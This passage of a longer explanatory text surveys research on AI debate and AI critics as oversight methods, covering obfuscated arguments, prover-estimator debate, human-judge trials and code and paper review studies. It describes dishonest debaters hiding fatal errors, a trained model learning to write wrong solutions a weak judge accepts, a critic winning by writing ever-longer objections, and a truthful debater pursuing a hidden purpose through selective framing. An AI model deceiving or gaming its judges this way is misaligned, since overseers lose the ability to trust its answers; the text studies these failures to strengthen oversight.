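The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the final question wrong. In the prime example, the opponent must already have worked out the true count for every range. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version in which an honest system needs only a moderate amount of computing. But that system has to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge, instead of expanding only the disputed part.

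Human judges may also reject a true premise that both systems accept, because it conflicts with what they already believe. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as only analogies, and the judge in their experiment was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels. In that test, the lying program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change the digit later, the judge was right 74.4 per cent of the time.

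### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics questions in which people played all the roles. In these debates, a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If it has to guess, it exposes the error 1 per cent of the time, no more often than a random audit of one step would. The other 99 per cent of the time, the judge finds that the disputed step is correct, just as it would be in a sound argument. A judge who began by thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong step would then put the chance that it is sound at 50.3 per cent.

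Everyone may still have good reason to doubt the whole argument. An engineer who knows that three similar towns paid about £740,000 for new street lamps should distrust an estimate of £594,000, even without knowing which line is wrong. But a judge can't reject every argument the opponent calls doubtful, because a dishonest opponent can call a sound argument doubtful too.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A dishonest debater argues that the number is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also find the factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain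 a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and checking the proof is easy. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Even in honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of individual steps to reach the right verdict. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong.

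### Doubting a step without naming the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with *prover-estimator debate*, which changes the opponent's task. The *prover* gives an answer and argues for it. The opponent, called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right.
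2. The prover breaks the argument into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. They break that subclaim down in the same way, until they reach a question that the human judge can answer.

At the end, the prover gains the difference between the estimator's probability and the truth if it correctly said whether the probability was too high or too low, and loses that difference otherwise. In earlier rounds, the prover can also win points by showing that the estimator's probabilities for the parts are inconsistent with its probability for the whole.

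In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can now reject the argument as a whole while giving each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. Both can hold if exactly one step is false. The prover has to dispute a probability, so it picks a step and claims that 99 per cent is too low. If it can't tell which step is false, it has a 99 per cent chance of picking a true step and gaining 0.01, and a 1 per cent chance of picking the false one and losing 0.99. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing on average by hiding an error so well that even the prover can't find it.

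Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits how much the prover can gain by lying, on average over many questions. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. But the required computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so a real debate would split an argument into a few parts at a time instead of 100. Their proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator. Nobody has those answers in practice, so training would have to find such an estimator without them.

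### Arguments that the stability condition excludes

Suppose instead that all 100 steps are true and the prover correctly judges them so. The estimator can still rate the whole argument as wrong and each step as 99 per cent likely to be right. The prover would win a dispute over any step, but it would gain only 0.01, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

To guarantee an honest prover a worthwhile reward, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

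Chance that the conclusion fails ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a small number. This has to hold however the errors are related, and at every level of the argument. Roughly speaking, ρ counts the separate ways to bring the conclusion down. It is 100 for the chain of 100 steps, because an error in any of them is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of failing, whereas the chain could be certain to fail.

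The condition therefore excludes long arguments in which every step is essential, such as most mathematical proofs, Schwartz's physics derivation, or a program that fails if any line is wrong. A conclusion that depends on a single figure can still meet the condition, because any doubt about the figure carries over to the conclusion without growing, so ρ is 1. The street-lamp estimate would probably pass too, because only a few of its figures could push it over budget.

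Splitting a long chain into smaller groups doesn't help, because the guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ in each round. If an argument has ten parts with ten steps each and all of them are essential, a useful training signal takes on the order of 100 debates. If ρ were 2 at each level, it would take about four debates.

A prover with an unstable argument loses even if the argument is correct, so the method errs toward rejecting correct arguments rather than accepting wrong ones. The prover might find a stable argument for the same conclusion, for instance by adding enough tests to a program that no single test is decisive. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that Lean can check.

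An earlier version of their own proof had an error in a central step. They had defined stability, the condition that everything else depended on, in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the mistake and corrected the definition.

### Does debate help human judges?

The early trials had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate beat advice from a single expert when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, debate without such an advantage didn't consistently help AI judges.

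In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, but didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).

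These percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The true rate after the debate could be from about 47 to 68 per cent, a range that includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debates moved people towards the right answer, but the result doesn't show that people did much better than chance afterwards. The study was designed so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain the low accuracy before the debate.

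In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways to help people find errors in AI-written answers. People judged whether single sentences were accurate, and the analysis covered 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. People without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time. People who saw two AI write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, were not significantly more accurate. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3 per cent of the time, significantly more often than either of these groups.

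The write-ups may have failed because people ignored them, since they neither helped when the fact-checker was right nor hurt when it was wrong. The debate also had only one turn, so it couldn't narrow the dispute to one small question. The advantage of showing evidence disappeared in a later round with more practised participants. In that round, showing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning made people less accurate.

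### Critics and false alarms

In a simpler arrangement, an AI critic lists flaws and a person makes the decision. Finding a flaw may be harder than judging someone else's objection. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments with people and AI systems in which criticising a critique was easier than writing the original critique.

AI critics can find many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to nearly everything could have scored well.

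Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured how often AI reviewers reject correct short programs. Reviewers that had to explain and fix faults rejected 5.9 per cent of them, compared with 3.7 per cent for reviewers that gave only a verdict. The first rate had initially appeared to be 20.3 per cent because some faulty programs were labelled correct. The code meant to verify one of the benchmarks had never run its tests. If 10 of 100 programs have bugs, a reviewer that also explains and fixes would reject about five correct programs and supply about nine working fixes.

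False alarms become more of a problem when developers train a critic to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent when training on the true answers. In early runs, however, the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain a real error.

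In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections. They endorsed a wrong answer in 7 to 20 per cent of cases. They invented objections in 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of cases on programming problems, and in under 2 per cent on another benchmark.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court files met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded to a claim. With an AI assistant that cited the documents, they worked 24 to 34 per cent faster and made fewer errors. They had fewer false positives, with no sign of more false negatives.

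### Less attention to the steps without a flag

A critic's list might lead people to read only the steps on it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by having 29 developers review programs with planted faults. In 24 reviews the developers worked alone, and in another 24 they started from a review by GPT-4, a model far weaker than current ones.

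The developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, and those who started from the AI review commented on 371. Each review covered about as many lines either way, but reviewers who had the AI's comments tended to choose the same lines. As in the studies of pull requests, comments are only a rough measure of attention.

The errors the developers found are stronger evidence. Developers working alone found a median of 50 per cent of the planted faults. Those given the AI reviews, which contained 42 per cent of the faults on average, also found a median of 50 per cent. They would have found about 71 per cent if they had kept the AI's findings and searched as well as developers working alone, assuming the AI and the developers found faults independently. Some overlap is likely, because both would tend to find the easy faults, but the developers seem to have added hardly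 anything of their own. They also saved no time, even in a third condition where the supplied review listed every planted fault.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This keeps their search independent, but it cannot save them time. A critic can also point people to places they normally skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals, and several singled out the AI reviewers for checking the raw code.

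A critic that says only true things still influences what the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a system can use this freedom for a hidden purpose and still win its debates. So a judge who reaches the correct verdict on the disputed step may still not have a fair picture of the rest.

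### Blind spots that critic and author share

An opponent can't point out an error that it doesn't recognise, and it is most likely to miss an error when it is the same model as the author. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer, which checks all of the company's internal pull requests and is part of the same model, Codex, as the code generator. More than 80 per cent of developers' reactions were positive, but those reactions don't cover errors that the reviewer didn't point out.

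*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found signs of this problem in a grader based on OpenAI's o3 model. The grader misjudged 28.9 per cent of the proofs o3 had written, compared with 23.3 and 16.9 per cent for two other sets of proofs, though the o3 proofs may have been harder to grade. Using a different model as the checker doesn't remove the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 55.8 per cent of another judging model's errors on a set of medical answers, compared with the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

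Giving the critic access to more information may help more than changing the model. For example, running a program can expose an error that looks natural on the page, because the error can still make the program fail. OpenAI found that a reviewer based on GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole program and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

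In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A debate between these systems would probably have missed these too, even though its rules allow an opponent to object to an omission. As with the consultation notes, a separate list of what a paper should contain might help.
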